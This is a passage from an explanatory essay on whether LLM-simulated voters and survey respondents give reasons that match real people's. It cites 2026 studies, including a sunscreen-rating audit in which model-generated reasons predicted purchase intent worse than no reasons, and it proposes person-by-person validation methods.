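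Asking the model repeatedly didn't help, because it made the same mistakes each time. Removing gender from the profiles cut the largest error for a gender group by 42% for Claude and 22% for Llama without lowering individual accuracy. The models had apparently given gender too much weight, so a rationale that began "As a woman" could have sounded natural while exaggerating gender's importance.

A simulation can predict more winners correctly while estimating vote shares less accurately. *General Decision Models* (2026) replaced the text-generating voters in an existing simulation of a US presidential election with a specialized decision model. The new version predicted the winner in 47 of 51 states (counting Washington, D.C.), one more than the original, but its errors in vote share were about twice as large.

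### Matching reasons person by person

A better test of whether simulated voters' rationales explain human elections would start by comparing each agent with the person it simulates. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from the profiles of real people in 28 European countries and compared the two groups' answers to 15 questions about attitudes. The synthetic answers were closer than the real ones to the typical answer for each profile, but they barely tracked the answers of the particular person behind it. If an agent can't reproduce a person's opinions, its account of that person's reasons is unlikely to be accurate.

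Researchers would then need to compare the reasons themselves. Pandey and Jajoo (2026) did this in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* with 94 Indian women who rated three sunscreens and explained their ratings. Language models sorted the explanations into seven kinds of reason, such as price or trust in the evidence, and marked each as counting for or against the product. Another model then predicted each woman's reasons from her background, her habits and the product description, without seeing her ratings or explanations.

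On 30 difficult cases, the model never produced the exact set of reasons the women had given. It found 62.5% of their reasons, but only 21% of the reasons it listed were theirs. It often repeated the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect her, but a model could easily list the same ingredients as an attraction. FlockVote's agents may have done something similar when they cited the three issues in their prompt.

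Pandey and Jajoo also tested whether the reasons helped a statistical model predict how likely each woman was to buy the product, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Reasons supplied | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| The woman's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Shuffled between cases | 1.85 |
| Generated by a language model | 2.28 |

The generated reasons were worse than no reasons. The sample is small and deliberately difficult, and language models did the coding, but the method could easily be used in an election. Researchers could interview voters as they leave the polling station, build an agent for each voter from information collected earlier, and have coders compare the two sets of reasons without knowing which belong together. If the agents' reasons don't match those of their own voters better than those of other supporters of the same candidate, they may contain only the standard arguments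 for that candidate.

People's stated reasons are also an imperfect benchmark. Wang's position paper cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made, after experimenters secretly switched the outcome. If agents' reasons matched people's, that would show that agents explain votes as people do, but both could be wrong about what caused the votes.

Researchers could help answer this question by giving a random half of a group of people and a random half of a group of agents the same new information, such as a candidate's record on hospitals, and seeing whether it changes the two groups' votes by similar amounts. Agreement on one kind of choice may not extend to others. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found that models resembled people in how context affected their choices, but not in how strongly they responded to features such as price.

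Wang adds that the evidence must rule out simpler ways of producing the same text. Researchers could show a second model only the persona and the finished vote, and ask it to invent a rationale. If the invented rationales match human voters' own reasons and predict their response to new information as well as the simulated voters' rationales do, the simulated decision has added nothing to the explanation.

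Researchers can still use models' explanations to form hypotheses for follow-up studies with people, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) recommends. If many simulated Pennsylvanians cited grocery prices, for instance, a pollster could ask real Pennsylvanians about grocery prices and about issues the prompt had left out.
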